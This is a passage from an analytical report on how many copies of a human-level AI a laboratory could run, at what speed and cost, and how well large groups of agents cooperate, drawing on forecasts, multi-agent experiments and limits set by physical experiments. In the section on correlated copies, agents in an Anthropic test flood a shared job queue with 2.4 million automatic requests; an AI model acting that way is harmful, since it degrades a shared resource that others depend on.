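That is the extreme end of the range, where the operator ignores cost altogether. Dean compares two less extreme arrangements on a thousand specialised chips of a kind he expected in 2027, running his model with 10 trillion parameters:

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per set of parameters, 440 copies on each | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
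| Ten chips per set of parameters, 10 copies on each set | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast, but the number of copies falls 440-fold and the total output falls about fifteenfold.

Even this probably overstates the speed, because Dean assumes that the links between the ten chips cause no delay. His model has 250 layers. If the chips exchange data four times per layer, each exchange must take less than a microsecond for the model to generate 1,350 tokens per second. On H100s with NVIDIA's standard software, just starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds, which alone would keep this model below 150 tokens per second. Specially designed chips could do better, but they would have to cut this delay at least ninefold to reach 1,350.

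Slowing copies down to run more of them also stops working at some point, because each copy takes up memory however slowly it runs. A laboratory would therefore probably run most copies at a moderate speed and a few at high speed where a long chain of reasoning delays the other copies' work.

### How quickly the population could grow

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold per year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms become about three times as efficient, needing about a third of the computation for the same result. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten.

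Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Prices to customers have fallen faster, 5- to 13-fold a year in the studies Genewein and colleagues cite, partly because providers compete and have learned to serve models more efficiently.

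MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. They multiply a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power available to run them. As evidence for the tenfold gain, they cite a fall in prices from $20 per million tokens for a GPT-3.5-level model in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model within three years.

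MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the tenfold gain with a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But in a footnote they derive a less favourable rule for language models, under which halving that cost takes about four times as much effective training compute. Ten times the training compute then makes copies only about three times cheaper, and the population grows about eightfold a year. After three years there would be 500 times as many copies, compared with nearly 16,000 times as many under the first rule. Both rates far exceed the growth of human research effort, which they put at less than 5% a year.

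The 25-fold figure assumes that developers use all their progress to run more copies at the same level of ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse think developers would often do better to run fewer, smarter copies, so they consider the figure an underestimate of how quickly total AI research effort would grow. They also expect hardware growth to slow eventually. Training runs could become about 10,000 times larger before reaching limits on electricity and other inputs, which would take less than a decade at recent rates.

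A single laboratory's computing power can grow faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that frontier laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A laboratory with human-level AI could therefore also try to rent more from others.

### The copies in "AI 2027"

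Dean's forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027 and uses 6% of its computing power to run its AI researchers. The table below gives Dean's projections and adds human-equivalent speeds, calculated with the 380-word yardstick.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second | Times human speed | Parameters |
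|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 28 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 35 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 43 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 52 | 2 trillion |

(Dean's summary gives a rounder and larger figure for the end of the year, about a million copies at fifty times human speed.)

Dean's forecast of computing power has held up well so far. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the start of that year and 1.74 million at the end. His forecast of speed looks more doubtful, because public models in autumn 2026 ran at 50 to 80 tokens per second, about a third of what he projected for early 2027. Providers choose speeds that their customers will pay for, so a laboratory may be able to run faster copies than it sells. But Dean's projected speeds also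 depend on specialised chips that he expects the company to design partly with AI.

OpenBrain's AI researchers keep finding better algorithms, so by the fourth quarter the model has shrunk to a fifth of its earlier size and become vastly superintelligent. Much of the increase in speed comes from the smaller model, and so from recursive self-improvement. The table therefore doesn't describe a laboratory that only copies a human-level model.

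### Rising computation per task

A fixed ability gets cheaper every year, but the newest abilities have often come from using more computation. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord notes that over seven years the leading models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters, while the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. METR found that over the same period, the length of tasks the best agents can complete half the time, measured by how long a person needs for them, grew exponentially. Ord asks whether this progress partly reflects higher spending on each task.

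He divides the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly wage for the AI. He takes the costs from a METR chart, which shows that the length of task each model can complete rises with spending and then levels off. At their lowest hourly cost, the agents ranged from $0.40 (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for the human software engineers.

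The cost per hour of human work rises steeply as a model approaches the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so one attempt cost about $10 on the shorter tasks and $240 on the longer ones. o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, and it failed half of them.

Ord finds that models with longer time horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, and he calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The evidence for a trend over time is weaker, because he did not plot costs against release dates, and two of the cheapest agents on his chart came out about a year apart. The chart also covers few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were provisional, so Ord suspects they may be several times too high.

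A new release can raise or lower the cost of achieving the best benchmark score, as results from 2026 show. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full run of Artificial Analysis' main set of tests cost $9,940 with Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, for a score only 5.7% higher. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task.

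The best model can cost far more to run than one that is nearly as good. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on one set of business tasks, but cost $3.48 per task compared with $0.03. On a fixed budget, a laboratory could run about a hundred times as many copies of the cheaper model, if that model could do the work.

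The laboratory can run fewer copies of a larger model because each token takes more operations. If a model reasons at greater length, it needs more tokens to do an hour's worth of human work, so the same number of copies does the work of fewer people.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If the whole sum bought AI labour at $0.40 an hour, it would pay for the equivalent of about 62 million full-time workers, each working 2,000 hours a year. At $350 an hour, it would pay for about 71,000. These rates, from Ord, are customer prices, which normally include the provider's profit, so a laboratory running its own model would get more labour for the same money.

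Current prices suggest an intermediate cost. Anthropic lists *Claude Fable 5.2* at $40 per million output tokens. If the model needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, work that takes a human an hour would cost $4 to $40 in output tokens, plus charges for input. This is well below a software engineer's hourly wage, but most of the range is far above the cost of Ord's cheapest agents.

If developers first reach human-level performance by spending very heavily on each task, the first human-level workforce will be much smaller than the formula gives for today's models. But it might not stay small for long. If costs fell fourfold per year, the rate for a fixed kind of work would drop from $350 an hour to $0.40 in about five years. If they fell thirteenfold per year, as some customer prices have, the same drop would take less than three years.

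Even a small AI workforce could matter if it did AI research. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that recent progress in AI has come from thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers. The 71,000 AI workers at $350 an hour would outnumber them, but would cost OpenAI its entire computing budget, leaving nothing for training models or experiments. If OpenAI spent only 6% of that budget on AI researchers, as OpenBrain does in Dean's forecast, it could afford about 4,300 of them at $350 an hour, or nearly 4 million at $0.40.

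## Can many copies together do what one cannot?

A group of copies can outperform a single copy by dividing a task, making many attempts and keeping the best, or combining different knowledge. Copies of one model can divide a task as well as any other group, but they gain less from repeated attempts and pooled knowledge because they tend to make the same mistakes and know the same things.

### Dividing, repeating and combining

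Copies can divide up only the parts of a task that can be done at the same time. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it builds on are complete. Agents, meaning copies that work through many steps by themselves with tools such as a code editor, take on steps as they become ready. If only twelve steps are ready, at most twelve agents can work, however many the laboratory could run.

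Repeated attempts help when most attempts fail but someone can recognise a success. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of working, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and a proof checker can pick it out. In fields with no such check, the copies must judge which of their thousand answers is best using the same model that wrote them.

How much extra copies help depends on how independent their attempts are. Suppose a model solves, on average, one problem from a set of a hundred. If it has a 1% chance at each problem, a thousand copies would solve practically the whole set, but if it always solves the same problem and never the others, a thousand copies would still solve only that one. Real models fall somewhere in between, and where they fall can't be inferred from a benchmark score based on single attempts.

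Even when attempts are independent, the best result improves slowly as their number grows. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. Bostrom's MegaEarth has more Einsteins because a larger human population contains rarer talents, but a million copies of one researcher vary only as much as that researcher's own performance does from day to day.

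Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike copies can be. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another group was told to make something impressive, and over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

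Copies that share a resource can also all adopt the same bad tactic. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents competed for places in a job queue and flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. A laboratory could give its copies different instructions and reading, but they would still have the same parameters.

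Copies can combine knowledge only if they have read or experienced different things and tell each other what matters. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the better one. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Dividing the knowledge therefore led to worse decisions when one context could hold all of it, and a group can gain from pooling knowledge only when there is too much for one copy.

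### The duplication exponent

Economists who study research describe researchers as "stepping on toes" when they duplicate or obstruct each other's work. The duplication exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much output a group loses this way. If N copies work at S times human speed, their rate of progress compared with one person's is:

progress = S × N^λ

If progress scales with the number of copies raised to the power λ, doubling the number of copies doubles progress at λ = 1, adds 41% at λ = 0.5, and adds nothing at λ = 0. Doubling the speed of each copy doubles progress whatever λ is, because a faster copy does the same steps in the same order and can use each result before it takes the next step.

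Suppose λ is 0.5 and a laboratory has 10,000 units of labour, where one unit is one copy at human speed. If nothing else holds the work back (waiting for experiments, for example), the way it uses them makes a hundredfold difference:

| Copies | Times human speed | Progress compared with one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

On real chips, speeding copies up reduces their number by a larger factor than the gain in speed. In Dean's example of a thousand chips, making each copy 30 times as fast cut the number of copies from 440,000 to 1,000. At λ = 0.5, having 440 times as many copies multiplies progress by only 21, so the fast arrangement would make 43% more progress, although it produces a fifteenth of the tokens. Above λ = 0.56, the larger group would make more progress. Pushing speed to the limit is rarely worthwhile: on Erdil's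 figures for GPT-4, going from 61 to 106 tokens per second leaves one copy instead of 980, which would increase progress only if λ were below about 0.08.

Toby Ord estimated λ for AI agents in his essay *Swarm Scaling* (September 2026), and Clark (2026) quotes his main results in *Import AI 475*. A swarm of four agents working in parallel needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore wrote about half as much as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time. This twofold speedup is what λ = 0.5 predicts, since 4^0.5 = 2.

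Ord estimates that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens from one agent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.48 to 0.70. The losses accumulate as the group grows. If λ stayed the same up to a million agents, which is far beyond what these figures can support, they would be worth between 730 and 15,600 times one agent. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

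Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical about large groups. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that adding agents increases speed more than intelligence, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that the measured gains are far smaller than forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume, though he admits that there are few experiments.

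Naam and Ord can both be right. Ord's figures compare a group's output with the tokens a single agent would need. If one agent gets only slightly better at hard problems with four times as many tokens, then a swarm ten times as large also gets only slightly better. A λ of 0.5 or 0.6 in this sense describes how much sooner a group finishes what one agent could do eventually, so it doesn't show that the group can solve problems that one agent never would.

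### Teams of people

Human groups lose output in similar ways. In experiments published in 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann had people pull on a rope. Eight people pulling together produced only about half the total force they could produce separately, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.66. Psychologists later found that part of the loss came from poor coordination and part from people making less effort in a group. Copies may not reduce their effort in this way, at least not for the same reasons.

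In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team had a day for each move, discussed it on a public forum and decided by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He later said he had never put as much effort into any other game, so the team evidently played far better than its average member would have. But several strong young players recommended moves to the voters, and one of them, Irina Krush, did much of the important analysis. The game is therefore at least as much evidence that good organisation around a few experts helps as that numbers help, and even with both, the team lost to one stronger player.

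Research teams have grown for decades. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, and found that teams increasingly outnumbered solo authors in nearly all fields and that teams' work attracted more citations. This is some evidence that groups produce better work than individuals, although a paper with more authors also has more people to cite and promote it.

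In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that small teams were more likely to produce work that displaced what came before, while large teams were more likely to develop existing ideas. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and measured whether later authors cited a work instead of the earlier work it built on, or alongside it. Most of the difference appeared when the same person moved between small and large teams, so a preference for small teams among original people doesn't fully explain it. Another possible explanation is that people form large teams for projects whose goals are already clear.

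If AI groups behave the same way, a laboratory might get more new ideas from thousands of separate small teams than from one huge one. Copying makes it easy to create those teams, but teams of identical copies may all come up with the same ideas.

### Experiments with small groups of agents

Whether a group of agents beats one agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of tasks included web research, financial analysis, software engineering and planning in a game. The paper compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents working separately, agents exchanging messages as equals, agents under a central coordinator, and a mixture of the last two.

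The group with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Agents exchanging messages as equals gained 9.2% on web research. Every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning, where each step changes what is possible at the next. Groups also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

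The way agents are organised also affects how errors spread. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups of separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, because there was no check on individual results before they were combined. A central coordinator reduced this to 4.4-fold. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicts the best form of organisation for 87% of the task configurations they had held back for testing.

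Each group in this experiment had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had fewer tokens. The experiment is a fair test of whether to split a fixed budget, but it is less informative about a laboratory with spare chips, which could add agents without reducing the budget of those already at work.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how many independent opinions a group really contains. They start from a standard formula in statistics:

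effective team size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the answers of any two members. The effective size is N when members answer independently (ρ = 0) and 1 when they always agree (ρ = 1). Even a modest correlation sets a low limit on the effective size. If ρ stays at 0.1, a million copies have an effective size of about 10.

The correlation may fall as a team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna model it with two parameters:

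ρ = c × N^(−γ)

(The paper's symbol for the exponent is β, but this report uses γ because β means something else later.) If γ is 0, the correlation never falls and the effective team size cannot exceed 1/c. If γ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^γ ÷ c, so γ limits the number of independent opinions much as λ limits progress. The effective size grows in proportion to N only if γ is 1 or more.

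The experiments used teams of 1 to 30 agents, mostly small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each agent first answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the others' answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an effective size of about 1.2. On mathematical word problems, debate removed most of the variety among the copies, leaving an effective size of 1.8, compared with about 6 when they revised alone.

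The word-problem result without debate fits c = 0.33 and γ = 0.25. If that curve continued, 10,000 copies would be equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and a million to about 96. Even these figures may be too high, because they include different wrong answers as variety. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each answer was right, the copies' successes and failures were so strongly correlated that the effective number of independent copies had a fixed ceiling in every condition.

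They also tested why debate seems to help. Some agents saw only their own previous answer, and others saw answers to unrelated questions. Agents that saw only their own answer improved their accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate always scored within 3 points of them. On the word problems, seeing unrelated answers worked about as well as seeing their own. The copies gained from reconsidering the question, which a single copy can do by itself.

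The ceiling rose only when Qwen was mixed with two models from other companies, Llama and Ministral. This poses a difficulty for the idea that copying alone leads to superintelligence, because a laboratory with one human-level model cannot get a second, independently trained one by copying. It would have to train another or rent a competitor's.

Adding agents can also make a team worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions in turn for three rounds, each with its own personality, beliefs and expertise. They tested a small version (7 or 8 billion parameters) and a larger version (70 or 72 billion) of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Adding agents never consistently improved the small models' results. The larger models typically improved up to some team size and then got worse, while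 the number of tokens rose with the square of the number of agents.

Li and colleagues suspected that longer conversations might be the problem, so they padded the shorter ones with neutral filler to equalise their length. The pattern remained. In abstract algebra, the larger Qwen model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the fall from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51, and the exact peak means little. Llama's score in logical subjects fell by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight, which is harder to attribute to chance.

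*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Wu, Liang and Hu had groups of 1 to 32 agents, running the model Kimi K2, build web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent fell as the group grew to about eight members, then rose.

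This doesn't mean that eight agents are best. An agent may use fewer tokens because it has less to do, and total token use rose with every increase in group size. The curve measures token use, and Wu and colleagues assess the software's quality separately. They identify the number of pairs that might need to talk as a plausible cause of the rise. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 32 form 496. A million would form about 500 billion, so they could not all talk to one another.

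The experiments differ in how well they apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. Two of them mainly used small or fairly old open models on short questions, where there was little work to divide. Kim and colleagues used leading commercial models and found that similar kinds of organisation worked best for newer models left out of their original analysis. Their finding that groups improve performance on divisible tasks and harm it on sequential ones is therefore likely to apply to the strongest systems. The optimal team sizes of four or eight are less likely to apply, since better models seem to coordinate better. Correlated errors may be more persistent, because they come from shared parameters, and Anthropic's agents produced identical branch names and story titles even though they ran on far more capable models.

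### What large groups achieved in 2026

The most impressive result by a large group of agents is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a group of 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, and it passed a formal check in the language Lean.

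The agents took about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, each averaged 41 tokens per second, and one agent at that speed would have needed a century to write as much. By the 380-word yardstick, the group did the equivalent of more than 2,000 working years of human thinking. At GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which Willison uses for a similar estimate, the tokens would cost $6.5 million.

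Each agent sent about three messages an hour, and the group wrote 48,000 tokens for every message, so the agents seem to have spent most of their effort thinking separately. Mathematics suits this way of working because an agent can prove a lemma without knowing much about the rest of the project, and a proof checker can reject bad work from any number of contributors.

Using many agents clearly made the proof quicker, but nobody has shown that it made the proof possible. OpenAI has not reported what 100 agents would have achieved with the same model, or with the same number of tokens. It launched the effort partly because its internal model had just improved sharply, so the better model may account for most of the success. The agents also started after OpenAI had heard rumours that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems, which was a reason to think a solution was within reach.

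Those rumours turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked on related problems with AI tools for almost a year and had a breakthrough in mid-August. They published their results when OpenAI announced its proof. OpenAI says its researchers and agents never saw that work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. A small team with AI assistance thus made major progress in the same area, though in months rather than days, which fits the view that a large group mainly adds speed.

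Anthropic came closer to a controlled comparison in a search for security flaws. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and another agent made the final decision on each one. The agents ran Claude Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, at a roughly constant rate. Agents working separately, each assigned its own section of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

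The coordinated group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the directories where the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The coordinated agents gained mainly from being free to search wherever flaws seemed likely. They also built their own tools and specialised. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The same arrangement with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 41 flaws, so using 45 agents did not make up for the difference between the models.

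Building software is harder to divide than searching it, because each part must fit the others. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating an online fantasy game. In groups of 80, Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared code and Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876, but they merged only a small fraction because so many conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files and merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, whether or not Anthropic assigned the agents roles or put one of them in charge.

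Groups have done better when a clear test shows what still needs doing. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C in two weeks, for just under $20,000. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system. At first each agent could work on a different failing test. But Linux is one large program, and when the agents moved on to it, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having each agent compile most of the Linux files with an existing compiler and test the new one on the rest, which differed for each agent. The model and the goal had not changed, so λ depended on how he arranged the work.

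The company Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a similar experience. It reported in January that when 20 agents of equal rank had to reserve their tasks in a shared file, they got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. That corresponds to a λ between 0.23 and 0.37. Cursor then divided its agents into planners and workers, and hundreds of them wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. (This says more about how much they could write than about how good the browser was.)

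Cursor later used this division of labour to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. According to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, planners run on the best models and split up the goal, while workers carry out the pieces on cheaper models, because few moments in a large project need the best model. Cursor suspects that its swarms scale well more because of how they use context than because they work in parallel. Planners don't fill their context with the details of the code, and workers don't have to keep track of the whole project. If so, one fast copy could get much of the benefit by switching between planner and worker, with a fresh context for each job.

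*Multiagent coding is the future* (Kalzumeus Software, 2026) is an enthusiastic user's account of Grimm, an in-house tool at the hedge fund Situational Awareness that runs from two to more than a hundred Claude agents together. With ordinary coding tools, the writer could sensibly supervise only two or three agents, and with just one he spent too much time waiting. When agents coordinate among themselves, human attention no longer limits their number to two or three. The fund has a large stake in Anthropic, which makes Claude, and one user's account cannot show how much more good software a hundred agents produce than ten.

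### Could AI organisations outdo human ones?

Human organisations lose much of their potential because information moves slowly between people. AI organisations might avoid this, because copies can share their memories in full, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that people underestimate the advantages AI workers will have simply because they are digital. A firm could copy its best employees, along with all their unwritten knowledge, or copy an entire successful team. Patel also imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai cannot personally follow some 200,000 employees, since spending one minute with each would take him well over a working year. Google could run as many copies of the AI version as it had chips for, so that one copy took part in every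 important decision and all of them pursued the same goals.

The copies would talk to everyone at once, but the firm would still have to combine what they learned. If 200,000 copies of the chief executive each reported to a central copy with a context of a million tokens, the central copy could read only five tokens from each, or about four words. The firm would therefore need layers of copies to summarise the reports, and it would lose detail at each layer, as human companies do. Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in much smaller groups, whose members must compress what they know into messages. The firm might avoid this loss by pooling what the copies have learned directly in their parameters, but it would then be training its model, not just copying it.

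AI groups may need less deliberate management than people have expected. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler placed agents in a simulated world where they could build on what others had left behind. Nobody assigned roles, but some agents became explorers and others builders or maintainers, and they formed clusters linked by a few well-connected agents. Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining a whole set of technologies. It helped less when the aim was to find a single record-breaking object, where separate attempts may do just as well.

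The management scholar Ethan Mollick used to think that people would have to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong, because AI can learn to organise work too. Epoch AI also expects developers to train future agents to work together, since today's agents often depend on roles that programmers fixed in advance. Such training could raise λ, and with it the value of every additional copy. But it would do so by improving the model, so a laboratory that relied on it would no longer be depending on speed and numbers alone.

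## What would still slow down a fast and numerous AI workforce?

Faster thinking shortens a project only to the extent that the project consists of thinking. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking. If its researchers think 100 times as fast, those 90 days shrink to less than one, but the other ten days remain. The project then takes about 11 days, which is about 9 times as fast, and even faster thinking could not make it more than 10 times as fast.

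The law also limits what anyone can infer from a speedup in one step. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. If coding used to take half of the staff's time, their output could at most double. For output to rise eightfold through faster coding alone, coding must have taken at least seven eighths of their time. More probably, AI sped up other work too, or much of the extra code was worth less.

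### Experiments that take their own time

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his website The Technium, that people who expect a sudden technological leap confuse intelligence with work. He quoted a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later has a working nanodevice. He called the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems "thinkism."

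Kelly's main example is ageing. Nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading everything biologists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them takes experiments on living organisms, which can go no faster than the cells being studied. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but someone has to test the simulation against real cells. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, but not that the results would be instant.

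Protein folding has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, which let computation replace further experiments. But it had learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that new concepts may also depend on contact with the physical world. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, a million fast copies might quickly exhaust what existing concepts allow and then have to wait for experiments.

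### Getting more from each experiment

Fast thinkers can reduce the waiting. They can plan each experiment more carefully, replace some with simulations, or run many at the same time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how well AI plans experiments in AI research. It gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code, so differences in programming skill didn't matter. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

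That gain is useful but small compared with a fiftyfold increase in thinking speed. The models also had no limit on thinking time between experiments, other than a total of 120 hours per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, so the advantage may be smaller on other problems. Models improved on this measure because developers trained better ones, and a laboratory that only copies its model cannot improve that way.

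Equipment limits research only once the researchers are good enough to use it well. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Codex agents wrote research papers using H100 chips instead of slower ones, an automated reviewer's average score for the papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agents designed their experiments too poorly for faster chips to help.

Running experiments in parallel can save time, but it takes more experiments. Suppose a chemist wants to find the highest safe setting among 1,024, and each test takes a week. Testing the middle setting first and then halving the range each week takes ten tests and ten weeks. Running 31 tests in the first week and 31 in the second takes 62 tests and two weeks. Finishing in one week takes 1,023 tests. Running tests in parallel works only if the chemist can list the possibilities in advance. If a result suggests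 an idea that nobody had before, the experiment to test that idea can't start until the result is in.

Simulation avoids physical delays where scientists know the underlying laws and have enough computing power. Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulation will work for new organisms or for weather over long periods, because nobody can simulate such complex systems precisely enough.

### Mathematics, software, drugs and chips

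Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, and a computer can check a formal proof, which is why OpenAI's 10,000 agents could settle the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. That result would have been impossible if Kelly's objection applied to every field.

Software experiments are mostly tests that run on computers, so a laboratory can run thousands at once. But a copy working at fifty times human speed would wait the equivalent of a full working day for a ten-minute test. Some questions also take calendar time to answer, such as whether customers still use a product after a year.

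Drug development would speed up much less than the AI's thinking. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for research and planning and six for trials in patients. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the drug still takes just over six years, making the process only 1.7 times as fast. More copies could prepare a hundred drugs for trials at the same time, so patients would get many more new drugs each year, even though each still took six years to test. Choosing better drugs to test would also help, since roughly nine in ten that enter human trials never reach the market. But a hundred trials would need a hundred groups of patients, and more copies of the AI wouldn't provide them.

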